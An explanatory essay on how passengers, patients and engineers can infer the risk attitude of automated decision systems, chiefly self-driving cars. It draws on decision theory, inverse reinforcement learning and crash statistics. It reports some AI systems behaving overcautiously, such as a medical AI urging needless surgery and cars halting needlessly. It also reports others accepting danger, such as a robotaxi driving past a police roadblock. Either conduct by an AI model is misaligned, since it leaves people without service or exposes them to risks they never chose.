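# Judging how an algorithm takes risks when its decision preferences are unknown

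## What is handed over with a risky decision

Delegating to an automated system means letting it choose and act in one's place, rather than just taking its advice. A passenger delegates to a driverless taxi, and an office manager delegates to a software agent that books travel and pays invoices. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the system's choice depends partly on its information about the odds and partly on its risk attitude, which is its tendency to accept or avoid an uncertain outcome when the alternative is a sure outcome of equal average value. The person who delegates can rarely look up that attitude. Researchers in risk analysis, economics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have therefore studied how people judge it and how accurate those judgments are.

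Suppose a Waymo robotaxi comes up behind a delivery truck stopped in its lane. The robotaxi can wait until the truck moves, or it can cross the double yellow line and go round, with some chance of meeting oncoming traffic. Waymo's cars were long known for caution. One San Francisco passenger interviewed in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. The cars now go round the truck. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic in a busy city.

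The company made the change, and passengers learned of it by riding. The woman with the furniture story now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation, though she finds some passes very close. In *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview published by WUKY, the same reporter explained that a car that used to give way in every tie at a four-way stop is now more likely to go first. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. That is a strong record, but it combines all the cars' choices on all their roads, so we can't tell from it how much danger one car accepts to save one passenger four minutes behind a truck.

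### Information and decisions

In *Two different aspects of biases in the use of AI*, the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2023) distinguished between using AI in risk analysis to manage information and using it to suggest and carry out decisions. She thought people seldom drew this distinction, perhaps because they mostly discuss AI as a processor of data. When software makes a decision under uncertainty, it applies a risk attitude that someone has built into it. That attitude may not match the decision-maker's, or the preferences of the people the decision affects, and managers, commanders and doctors do not always know what it is.

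Her article *Preferences in AI algorithms* (2024) made the argument in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues introduced the article through the practical questions it raises about how to identify the risk attitude that a tool's output implies, and how to communicate and perhaps modify that output before anyone uses it in an analysis.

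*Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's facts from its risk attitude. Someone can generally check whether the facts are right, but for decisions, she writes, "there is no 'right' risk attitude", and decision-makers may feel differently about the same gamble. So a system can pass every factual check and still choose badly for the person it serves. This can happen when the analyst doesn't know who will use the system, when the system serves a group whose members disagree, or when its recommendations reflect what crowds of people decided in the past under other conditions. The user's risk attitude may also change after the system has been matched to it. For example, a racing skipper's appetite for risk may change halfway through a regatta when a rival does unexpectedly well.

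Paté-Cornell's medical case concerns a woman whose mammogram was essentially negative apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy was also negative, but the image was still somewhat fuzzy, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. Paté-Cornell describes the system as risk-averse and apparently tuned to the general population. The patient was less risk-averse and knew her own and her family's medical history. She got a second opinion, declined the test, and was free of cancer twenty-five years later.

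The happy ending is weak evidence that the decision was sound, since a gamble's outcome depends partly on luck. The case also combines several differences between the patient and the system. She had information that the system lacked, and she cared about the infection risk and the pain of surgery, which might count for little in a system built to catch cancers. That last difference is one of trade-off weights, meaning how much of one good a decision-maker gives up for another. Trade-off weights and risk attitude together make up a system's decision preferences, and a patient's preferences can differ from the system's in either respect. The case does show that the patient needed to know which preferences lay behind the recommendation, and patients can seldom find that out.

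An autonomous drone may act before anyone can object. According to Paté-Cornell, the United States requires human judgement in drone combat, while some other countries have used fully autonomous drones. A US commander under attack can strike back at once, or hold back briefly in the hope of a truce and risk heavy losses. With a fully autonomous system, the developers would have settled that trade-off in advance through the attitude to risk they encoded. The system might destroy an innocent target, or lose a real one by being too cautious. Paté-Cornell concludes that a commander must be able to observe and stop such a system, but concedes that this ability may make it vulnerable and ineffective.

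Neither half of her distinction is perfectly clean. She grants that the AI treatment of information is "not truly free of values", because someone chooses the data and the focus. Preferences can enter more deeply when, for example, developers train a tumour detector to count a missed cancer as ten times worse than a false alarm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats this as a design choice. Developers can build preferences into training, or they can train a preference-free predictor and apply preferences to its output afterwards. The paper derives conditions under which the second approach is optimal. If developers have built preferences into training, checking the information will not be a purely factual exercise.

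### Expected utility and risk aversion

Risk has no agreed definition. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list seven in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* because they judged that earlier attempts to impose a single one had failed. The most useful here defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something that humans value. Risk perception is a person's own judgement of risk, which here means how likely and how bad she thinks the harms from a system's choices are. It differs from risk attitude, since two passengers may agree that a pass carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash and one may still want the car to wait.

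Economists have a standard way of keeping the odds and the preferences apart. In the model that Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, a person assesses how likely each outcome of each action is, assesses the utility of each outcome (its value to her), and takes the action with the greatest expected utility. If an action leads to outcomes w₁, w₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

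expected utility = p₁U(w₁) + p₂U(w₂) + …

The probabilities are information, while the function U represents preferences, and its shape determines the risk attitude. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* uses the conventional labels for these attitudes. When two options have the same probability-weighted average, a risk-neutral decision-maker is indifferent, a risk-averse one prefers the safer option, and a risk-seeking one prefers the riskier option. A risk-averse decision-maker may also choose the safer option when its average is worse.

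How much worse depends on the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the decision-maker finds exactly as good as the gamble. Risk aversion, in the technical definition that Aven and colleagues give, means that the certainty equivalent is lower than the gamble's average. The usual measure of its strength is

−U″(w) / U′(w)

where U′ is the slope of the utility function (what one more unit is worth) and U″ is the rate at which that slope changes. If each further unit is worth less than the one before, U″ is negative and the measure comes out positive. Dividing by U′ removes the arbitrary scale: multiplying U by ten changes no choice, and it leaves the ratio alone too.

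Suppose a route planner must choose between two roads. One has a certain delay of 10 minutes. The other is usually clear but has a 10% chance of a 90-minute delay, so its average delay is 9 minutes. A risk-neutral planner chooses the second road because its average delay is shorter.

A second planner has the utility function U(w) = −exp(−0.02w), with w in minutes gained, so that a delay is a negative w. Its risk aversion is 0.02 per minute at every value of w. For the two roads it computes:

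- Sure delay: U(−10) = −exp(0.2) ≈ −1.221
- Gamble: 0.9 × U(0) + 0.1 × U(−90) ≈ −(0.9 + 0.1 × 6.050) ≈ −1.505

The sure delay scores higher, so this planner takes it. The certainty equivalent is the w that solves −exp(−0.02w) = −1.505, which is about −20.4. The planner therefore treats the gamble as equal to a sure loss of about 20.4 minutes, more than twice the gamble's average loss, because this function counts a 90-minute delay as about 23 times as bad as a 10-minute one, although it is only nine times as long.

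Both planners have the same map and traffic data, and both work correctly, but neither suits every passenger. Someone with half an hour to spare before a flight will still catch it after the certain 10-minute delay, so they should avoid the gamble. Someone with only five minutes to spare will miss the flight after that delay, but has a 90% chance of catching it on the other road.

It also matters whose planner it is. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Risk imposition by artificial agents* that whether designers should allow for risk aversion depends partly on whether the machine stands in for individual users or for higher-level agents such as designers and regulators. Over 10,000 independent trips, the gambling planner causes about 90,000 minutes of delay, almost certainly less than the cautious planner's 100,000. A fleet operator who cares only about the total therefore has a good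 reason to want risk neutrality. That reason weakens if one snowstorm can delay every car at once, and a lower total doesn't help a passenger who misses a flight. So even if there is no single right value, some values can be clearly better for a given purpose.

All this assumes that there is a utility function to find. Paté-Cornell explicitly supposes a system that follows decision analysis, with a function that analysts have embedded in it and all outcomes measured in one unit, such as dollars. Many current systems learn their behaviour from data and contain no such function, but they can still have a risk attitude. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found stable risk preferences that differed from model to model. Alignment tuning, the training that makes models harmless, helpful and honest, raised their risk aversion. A ten percent increase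 in a model's ethics scores reduced its risk appetite by two to eight percent. A developer need not have chosen a model's level of caution. It can be a by-product of training for something else, in which case the developer may know as little about it as the user does.

### Trust, reliance and three kinds of error

The risk attitude built into a piece of advice does limited harm if a person weighs the advice before acting. Rethink Priorities' *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* makes this point about chatbots, which affect society mostly through the humans who use them, whereas AI agents act directly. But advice can become delegation without anyone deciding that it should. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *New Research Identifies “Agentic Loafing”* (2026), reports on clinicians who stop using AI as a tool and just ratify its judgements. They can then blame the algorithm for bad outcomes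 and take credit for good ones. A clinician who signs every recommendation unread has effectively delegated the decision, whereas the patient who declined surgery had only received advice.

Much of the research explains why people hand over a decision or keep it in terms of trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Initial trust is the willingness to depend on a system before having any experience of it. Reliance is what the person then does, whether that is leaving the system in charge, watching it or taking over. Trust and reliance don't always match. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

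Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust leads people to use a system where they should not, and distrust leads them to reject one that would have served them. Matching trust to capability does not account for risk attitude, though, because the two route planners are equally capable but take risks differently. Calibration here therefore has to mean that a person's expectations of a system match what it does. Poor calibration can lead to over-delegation, in which someone delegates a decision that she would have kept had she been correctly informed.

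A passenger stuck behind the delivery truck could misjudge three things. The first is the car's competence, meaning whether its sensors detect an oncoming cyclist and whether it steers the path it has planned. The second is its risk attitude. She may expect it to wait for an empty road, perhaps because she would, when it will pull out with a van 200 metres away. The third is the danger of the situation, which she may misjudge even if she knows the car perfectly, because the crest of a hill hides the oncoming traffic.

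The best-known failures of trust in automation are errors about competence. Lee and See recall the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and whose ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. An error about risk attitude needs no malfunction. It can also sit beside a sound judgement of competence, or the reverse. One San Francisco driver told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself when it is safe, and that she would rather not wait behind a Waymo halting fully on an empty street. Yet she does not entirely trust the cars to judge the risk. Her own preferences lean towards the bold move, and her doubt is about whether the car can tell when the move is safe. (Waymo says that it designs its cars to come to a full stop.)

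From outside, it is hard to tell the kinds of error apart or identify their causes in the car. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in one of them a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A passenger would have had no way of knowing whether the software failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised an obstruction and rated driving past it as acceptable. The recall that followed, for trouble with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, suggests a failure of competence.

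The difference affects what people need to be told. Crash statistics can correct a passenger who underrates the car's competence, but they don't show how small a gap the car accepts, and knowing both would not help her see the road beyond the hill. Errors can also cancel out. A passenger who overestimates both the car's boldness and the road's safety may take over exactly when a well-informed passenger would, so observing when she relies on the car would not be enough to reveal either error.

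## What watching the system can and cannot reveal

A passenger who wonders how much risk her self-driving car accepts can watch how it drives. On one trip across a city, she sees it make hundreds of decisions about when to pull out, how closely to follow and whether to stop at an amber light. These decisions are evidence of the car's preferences, but very different preferences can produce the same action.

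### One gap, several explanations

Suppose a self-driving car turns left across oncoming traffic through a gap that someone watching would have let pass. The car may accept more risk than the observer does, it may have better information, or it may have misjudged the gap. Better information is possible because, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a Waymo builds a detailed 3D model of its surroundings and detects pedestrians and cars that a human driver might struggle to see.

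A little arithmetic shows how completely these explanations can coincide. Imagine a planner that turns whenever the estimated chance of a collision, multiplied by the cost it assigns to a collision, comes to less than the time saved. Measure everything in seconds of delay, and let the turn save 20 seconds. Here are three cars that might be facing the gap:

| Car | Real chance of collision | Estimated chance | Cost assigned to a collision | Expected cost of turning |
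|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 million seconds | 10 seconds |
| Sharp-eyed | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 million seconds | 10 seconds |
| Mistaken | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 million seconds | 10 seconds |

The sharp-eyed car has detected that the oncoming van is slowing down, and the mistaken car has wrongly registered it as slowing down. All three cars turn, so the passenger can't tell from the back seat which one she is in. She might want a gentler setting in the bold car, could relax in the sharp-eyed one, and ought to worry about the mistaken one's competence.

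The table varies the trade-off weight on a collision and keeps risk attitude neutral, but risk attitude would be no easier to infer from the car's behaviour. When a manoeuvre has only one bad outcome, a risk-averse car and a risk-neutral car that gives collisions a high weight can behave identically, because the choice depends only on how bad a crash is relative to the wait. To tell them apart, an observer needs to see choices among outcomes of differing severity, such as a scrape, a long delay and a serious crash.

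Misjudging what a system was able to do also distorts inferences about its preferences. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied the reverse problem, in which a robot has to work out what a person wants. In their example, a user steers a robot arm by joystick to carry a cup of coffee, and her best attempt spills three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright concludes that she wanted to spill. A robot that underestimates her abilities may learn nothing, because if she could act in only one way, she would act that way whatever her goal. They prove that these are the worst outcomes of overestimating and underestimating a user's abilities, and they prefer underestimating because it avoids confident mistakes.

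A passenger makes the same overestimate when she assumes her car can see round a parked van and so reads a late, hard brake as a preference for speed. Waiting for the car to show everything it can do won't help much either. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and who strongly prefers tilting. After 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that she has ever flipped it. Similarly, observers will rarely see a car's other options if it usually takes the one it scores highest.

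### Inferring preferences in theory

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm looks for a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, someone observes a policy and tries to infer the reward function that produced it.

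In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell named the main obstacle "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Amin and Singh explain why in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A reward function that scores every action equally makes all behaviour optimal, and multiplying every score by ten changes no choice. Those cases are easy to set aside, but reward functions that really differ may also recommend the same actions in the observed environment. More observation of the same kind does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, although observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can reduce it.

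*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) isolates the part of the problem that concerns risk attitude. It models an agent that chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of U(total reward), where the reward describes the task and the shape of U represents the agent's risk attitude. Even when the observer has full knowledge of the reward, the odds and the policy, more than one function U usually fits.

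In the previous section, a route planner with a risk aversion of 0.02 per minute chose a certain 10-minute delay over a 10% chance of a 90-minute one. Any planner of the same type with a risk aversion above about 0.0026 would do the same, so an observer who sees that choice learns only that the planner's risk aversion is above about 0.0026. Planners at 0.01 and 0.05 would look identical in this test, but they would choose differently if the certain delay grew to 25 minutes. The planner at 0.01 would switch to the gamble, because it treats the gamble as equal to a sure delay of about 14 minutes. The planner at 0.05 would stay on the certain road, because it treats the gamble as equal to a sure delay of about 46 minutes. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that two risk attitudes can fit everything an observer has seen in one environment and lead to entirely different behaviour in another.

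Their proofs also indicate that risk attitude has no effect on behaviour when outcomes are certain, so a passenger can learn almost nothing about it from a smooth trip on an empty road. She can learn much more from varied choices. If the planner prefers a certain delay of 20 minutes to the gamble, but prefers the gamble to a certain delay of 25, its risk aversion must lie between about 0.019 and 0.026. Lazzati and Metelli show that an observer who saw the optimal behaviour for every possible set of odds and rewards could identify U exactly. No passenger sees nearly that much, and she also doesn't know the car's reward function. Lazzati and Metelli regard learning the reward and the risk attitude together as the most challenging version of the problem.

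One risk attitude can also produce different actions in the same traffic. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do at each point of a small game with monetary rewards, and ten chose differently depending on how much they had already collected. If a car's planner had a utility function over the whole trip, it might take a gap or leave it depending on how late the car was running. A passenger who wasn't keeping track of the time would see only inconsistent behavior.

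Researchers can still infer risk attitudes from behaviour if they are willing to make assumptions. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) reports a method that recovered human driving styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It captured participants' behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model, especially where collisions were possible. That is good evidence that driving contains information about risk attitude, but the method assumes a particular family of risk measures, and a good fit does not rule out the alternatives. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) describes a method in which the observer designs the environments where the agent must act, over many rounds. A test engineer could do this, but a passenger cannot control the traffic. The method also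 assumes a finite list of candidate attitudes that includes the true one.

All these methods require the agent to act optimally, or at least to err in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and just output the behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For example, a car that tries to avoid crashes and plans well behaves exactly like a car that seeks crashes and plans as badly as possible.

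Most of the paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Some of the absurd pairs are among the simplest available, and the perverse twin is about as simple as the sensible explanation. This argument relies on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and according to the paper, nobody has settled what counts as one. Observing the agent in more environments wouldn't necessarily help either. The paper concludes that an observer has to make assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply.

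Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about machines that observe humans, and a passenger observing a car is in a better position than their theorem suggests. She can rule out that her car is programmed to crash because she knows something about carmakers, their engineers and their lawyers. She would need the same kind of background knowledge to tell whether the car accepts high risks or underestimates them. An engineer could get that knowledge by inspecting the sensors and the software.

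According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is often unnecessary to find the one true reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same result in a given application. A passenger who takes the same route every morning can learn what her car does at each junction without knowing why. The reason starts to matter when conditions change, which is also when she most needs to predict what the car will do. In heavy rain, the sharp-eyed car may lose its advantage and wait for a larger gap, while the bold car goes on accepting the higher risk. A new city or a software update raises the same problem.

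### Too few crashes to learn from

She could stop asking about the car's preferences and judge it by its results, but that is hard because serious crashes are rare even for bad drivers.

Suppose a cautious car has a serious crash once per 1,000,000 miles on average and a risky car once per 100,000 miles, and a driver doesn't know which of them she has. If crashes happen at a constant rate, the chance of covering n miles without one is exp(−n/1,000,000) for the cautious car and exp(−n/100,000) for the risky one. By Bayes's rule, crash-free driving multiplies the odds in favour of "cautious" by the ratio of these two chances:

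exp(n/100,000 − n/1,000,000) = exp(0.000009n)

After 10,000 miles, perhaps a year's driving, the multiplier is exp(0.09), or about 1.09. If she started with even odds, her belief that the car is cautious should rise from 50% to only about 52%, because the risky car also has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 miles without a serious crash. Reaching 95% means reaching odds of 19 to 1, which from even odds takes ln(19)/0.000009, or about 327,000 crash-free miles, nearly 33 years at 10,000 miles a year.

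Her starting belief matters far more than her experience:

| Starting belief in "cautious" | After 10,000 crash-free miles | After 100,000 crash-free miles | After 10,000 miles with one serious crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 21% | 1% |
| 50% | 52% | 71% | 10% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 50% |

Two owners who begin at 10% and 90% and then drive identical cars for a year without incident should still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. A crash, which owners hope never to have, is much more informative. It multiplies the odds by one-tenth, and undoing that would take about 256,000 crash-free miles. This is how an ideal reasoner would update. People learn from experience differently, but they can't get more information from the same miles than an ideal reasoner would.

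"Cautious" in this calculation means only that the car has a low crash rate. A timid car with poor sensors and a bold car with excellent ones could both crash once per million miles, so even after riding 327,000 miles she could not tell which preferences the car had.

Safety engineers face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to cover to demonstrate their reliability. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, then n failure-free miles establish that level of reliability with confidence C when

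n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. And that is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what a fleet with some failures would need, and repeated the exercise for injuries and for crashes of all kinds:

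| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

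"Power" here means the chance that the test detects a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods such as simulation and scenario tests.

When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the fleet's successor, Waymo, has now driven 271 million driverless miles with, by its own count, 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of roughly 50 million of those miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans. Waymo has therefore passed the RAND table's thresholds for injuries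 and ordinary crashes. For deaths, 271 million miles is just short of the distance needed with a perfect record and a small fraction of the billions of miles needed otherwise.

Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would not be available before the cars went into service, and it came from running them in service. A passenger can now use the fleet's record, which is far stronger evidence than her own experience and should change her starting belief substantially.

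The record still averages over successive versions of the software, including versions from before Waymo made its cars more assertive. Suppose the old rate was exactly 1.28 crashes per million miles and an update raised it by a fifth. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting the change with the same confidence and power would take about 145 million miles, more than half of all the driverless miles Waymo has reported. Developers may well have replaced the software again by then. Researchers therefore use surrogate safety measures, such as following distance, which they can measure on every trip.

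### Preferences that nobody wrote down

If a car's behaviour is ambiguous and crashes are rare, the obvious alternative is to look for its preferences in the software. Depending on how the developers built the car, the software may not contain any preferences that can be read.

In a modular design, separate programs detect objects, predict where they will go and plan the car's path. The planner may generate several candidate paths, score each one with a formula and follow the best-scoring one. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes one such planner, PDM-Closed, whose written scoring function closely resembles that of nuPlan, the benchmark on which researchers test it. An engineer can read the planner's trade-offs directly from this function. Its priorities are roughly those of the benchmark's designers, which may differ from those of people who ride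 in cars. A formula can also separate trade-off weights from risk attitude. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) does this by attaching one set of numbers to the averages of quantities such as travel time and tolls, and another to their variance.

An engineer with access to a modular car could therefore explain its behavior at the left turn by comparing the collision probability it estimated with the sensor recordings and checking the penalty its planner assigned to a collision. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular approach. The paper also criticizes handwritten rules because they can make a car overly conservative and may need reworking for each new kind of scenario.

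An end-to-end driving system uses a neural network to turn raw sensor data directly into control commands, with no handcrafted rules in between. The network learns to do this from simulated driving or human demonstrations. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists advantages such as a simpler pipeline and performance that improves with more data, but names low interpretability as the primary challenge, since it is difficult to understand why the network makes its decisions. There may be no line of code or single number in the network that represents how heavily the system weighs a collision.

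Tesla has made this a selling point. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, published a long defence of end-to-end learning on 25 October 2025, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is the company's driver-assistance software.) *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces his text, in which he writes that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. His example is a car that can either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the car's view extends far enough ahead to show that it is empty. Teslarati, a trade publication, quotes him as saying that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that they learn values aligned with human values by training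 on human data.

He has a point about the puddle. Nobody could write a rule for every such case, and a fixed penalty for crossing the line would sometimes send the car through the water needlessly. But his claim about alignment is harder to accept. Drivers differ in how much risk they take, so "what humans value" is a mixture, and a network trained on it could end up bolder or more timid than any particular owner. The claim also assumes that the network learns the reasons behind human driving. *Old-School Planners* collects evidence that learned planners often pick up shortcuts instead, such as copying the expert driver's previous action or relying on the car's current state of motion. A car that uses such shortcuts may enter the oncoming lane without weighing the risk as a human would. This is another possible explanation for the left turn, and an engineer would struggle to confirm or exclude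 it by looking at the network.

Many designs lie between these extremes. Some planners use a learned scoring function to choose among sampled paths, so an engineer can see how a path scored but may not see why. Others, such as the research systems SafetyNet and InterFuser, put handwritten checks around a learned planner. These checks can limit what the car does, but they don't explain its choices within those limits. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a review from January 2026, found that classical modular designs still dominated deployment, while the intermediate ones were starting to appear in industry. The developer could therefore look up the preferences of some automated cars but would have to run experiments to learn those of others, and the owner usually can't do either.

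### How drivers explain their cars

For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (February 2026), Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 people in the United States who had owned and driven a semi-autonomous car for at least six months. These cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver must be ready to take over and, in most of them, must watch the road the whole time. The researchers recruited through social media, an online volunteer platform and flyers at charging stations. Thirteen of the drivers were men, and twelve drove Teslas. Each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes and covered how the driver had set up the car, what it had done that surprised them and how they had responded. The researchers then coded the transcripts in several rounds, building their categories from what the drivers had said.

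They were looking for folk theories, the informal explanations people construct for a system they can't inspect. Many of the theories concerned what the car could see. One driver thought it stopped in cities because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had crossed Montana and North Dakota, believed it needed steady input and couldn't keep going on empty roads. A third said his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. A driver whose car had swerved round a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes seems to have concluded that it recognised some kinds of object and missed others.

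Other theories were about how the car made decisions. One driver said that at complicated junctions the car would be "trying to figure out which way to go" and would seem to commit to the wrong road. He also thought it hesitated at left turns because its software was too cautious, and that it would drive more smoothly if the engineers relaxed the precautions. He may be right, but he had no way to check. A car that cannot judge the speed of oncoming traffic would hesitate in the same way, and relaxing its precautions would then be a bad idea.

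Even drivers with theories about phantom braking, in which a car brakes suddenly for no visible reason, could not explain it. One man guessed that an optical illusion made the front camera register a hole in the road, but admitted he didn't really know. A woman whose car had braked at 75 miles per hour suspected the shadows of overpasses. Both blamed perception, and neither seems to have considered that the car might have detected something ambiguous and braked as a precaution because its tolerance for risk was very low. Fixing a perception fault requires better cameras or better recognition, whereas fixing excessive caution requires a different threshold for braking.

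The study's most direct evidence on risk attitude comes from the driving profiles. Perry and Ammari list Tesla's as Chill, Average, and Assertive or "Mad Max". The names suggest an order, but the drivers did not know what each mode optimised, so they learned by trial and error. One started very cautiously and turned up the aggressiveness as he got used to the software. Another set his lane changes to "Mad Max", his highway driving to "Assertive" and his speed to 5% over the limit. A driver who tried the more aggressive mode found it more human, because people roll through stop signs all the time. A woman who tried Chill found it "way too conservative" because it came to a complete stop at speed bumps, which the drivers behind her might not expect.

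Switching a car between driving profiles is a rather good experiment. If nothing else changes, the car has the same sensors and recognition software in both modes, so a difference in how it drives on the same road probably reflects a difference in preferences. This removes much of the ambiguity between preferences and perception that a passenger faces after seeing only one mode. But the comparison only ranks the profiles. The driver can learn that "Assertive" takes smaller gaps than "Chill", but not whether it adds one serious crash per ten million miles or one per hundred thousand, because a few weeks in each mode will almost certainly pass without any.

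The woman who disliked Chill ran into this limit with another setting. She kept her following distance at one, the closest available, because other drivers cut in whenever she left more room. Then she read about a crash that Tesla had blamed on a driver's use of the same setting. She could see cars cutting in every day, but she hadn't seen the added danger of following closely until she read the news report. She then used some of the car's automated features less, but the report gave her no way to weigh one hazard against the other.

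Most of the drivers had no better source of information. Only one described using the built-in button that sends a recording to the engineers, and he never found out what happened to the recordings. None knew whether other owners had the same problems in the same places, although the manufacturer had data from the whole fleet and presumably could have found out.

Perry and Ammari interviewed sixteen drivers, most of whom were men and most of whom drove Teslas. A sample like this can show what kinds of theory drivers form, but not how common each kind is. Perry and Ammari acknowledge these limits, and also that drivers may have misremembered and that updates have probably changed some of the cars' behaviour since. They recorded what drivers believed about their cars but didn't test the cars, so the study can't establish which theories were true.

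## Starting from trust in the developer and checking whether it is earned

Someone taking her first ride in a self-driving car hasn't yet seen it make a decision, but she usually knows who made it and may start from her opinion of that company. That opinion matters because a year of crash-free driving will barely change it. Several studies have measured how much people rely on the maker's name when judging a self-driving car, but they could not test whether that reliance was justified because the cars did not exist yet.

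### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Older technologies posed the same problem. Few people can judge for themselves how dangerous a pesticide is, but many have an opinion of the authorities that regulate it. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, defined social trust as the willingness to rely on those responsible for managing technology, medicine, the environment and other matters of public safety.

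In the same year, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people about 25 hazardous technologies and activities. Participants rated the risks and benefits of each, how much they knew about it, and how much they trusted the authorities in charge. For hazards that people knew little about, greater trust correlated strongly with seeing less risk and more benefit. For hazards that people knew well, the correlations were not significant. Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge.

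If that is right, a new passenger should judge a self-driving car largely by her opinion of whoever is responsible for it, and rely on that opinion less as she learns about the car. The second part of this prediction is now doubtful. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered replication of the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. Trust still went with lower perceived risk, which fell by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation rise in trust. But the link was slightly stronger for hazards that people felt they knew well (0.18) than for those they felt they knew poorly (0.15), the reverse of the original result.

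Pauer and colleagues suggest that the first study may have produced a false positive because its sample was small, or that people may have changed since 2000, when far less information was available online. In an unplanned analysis, trust predicted perceived risk only very slightly better (0.13 against 0.10) when people felt they had little personal control over a hazard. That would fit a passenger who has given up the steering wheel, and it would give her no reason to stop relying on trust once she understood the car.

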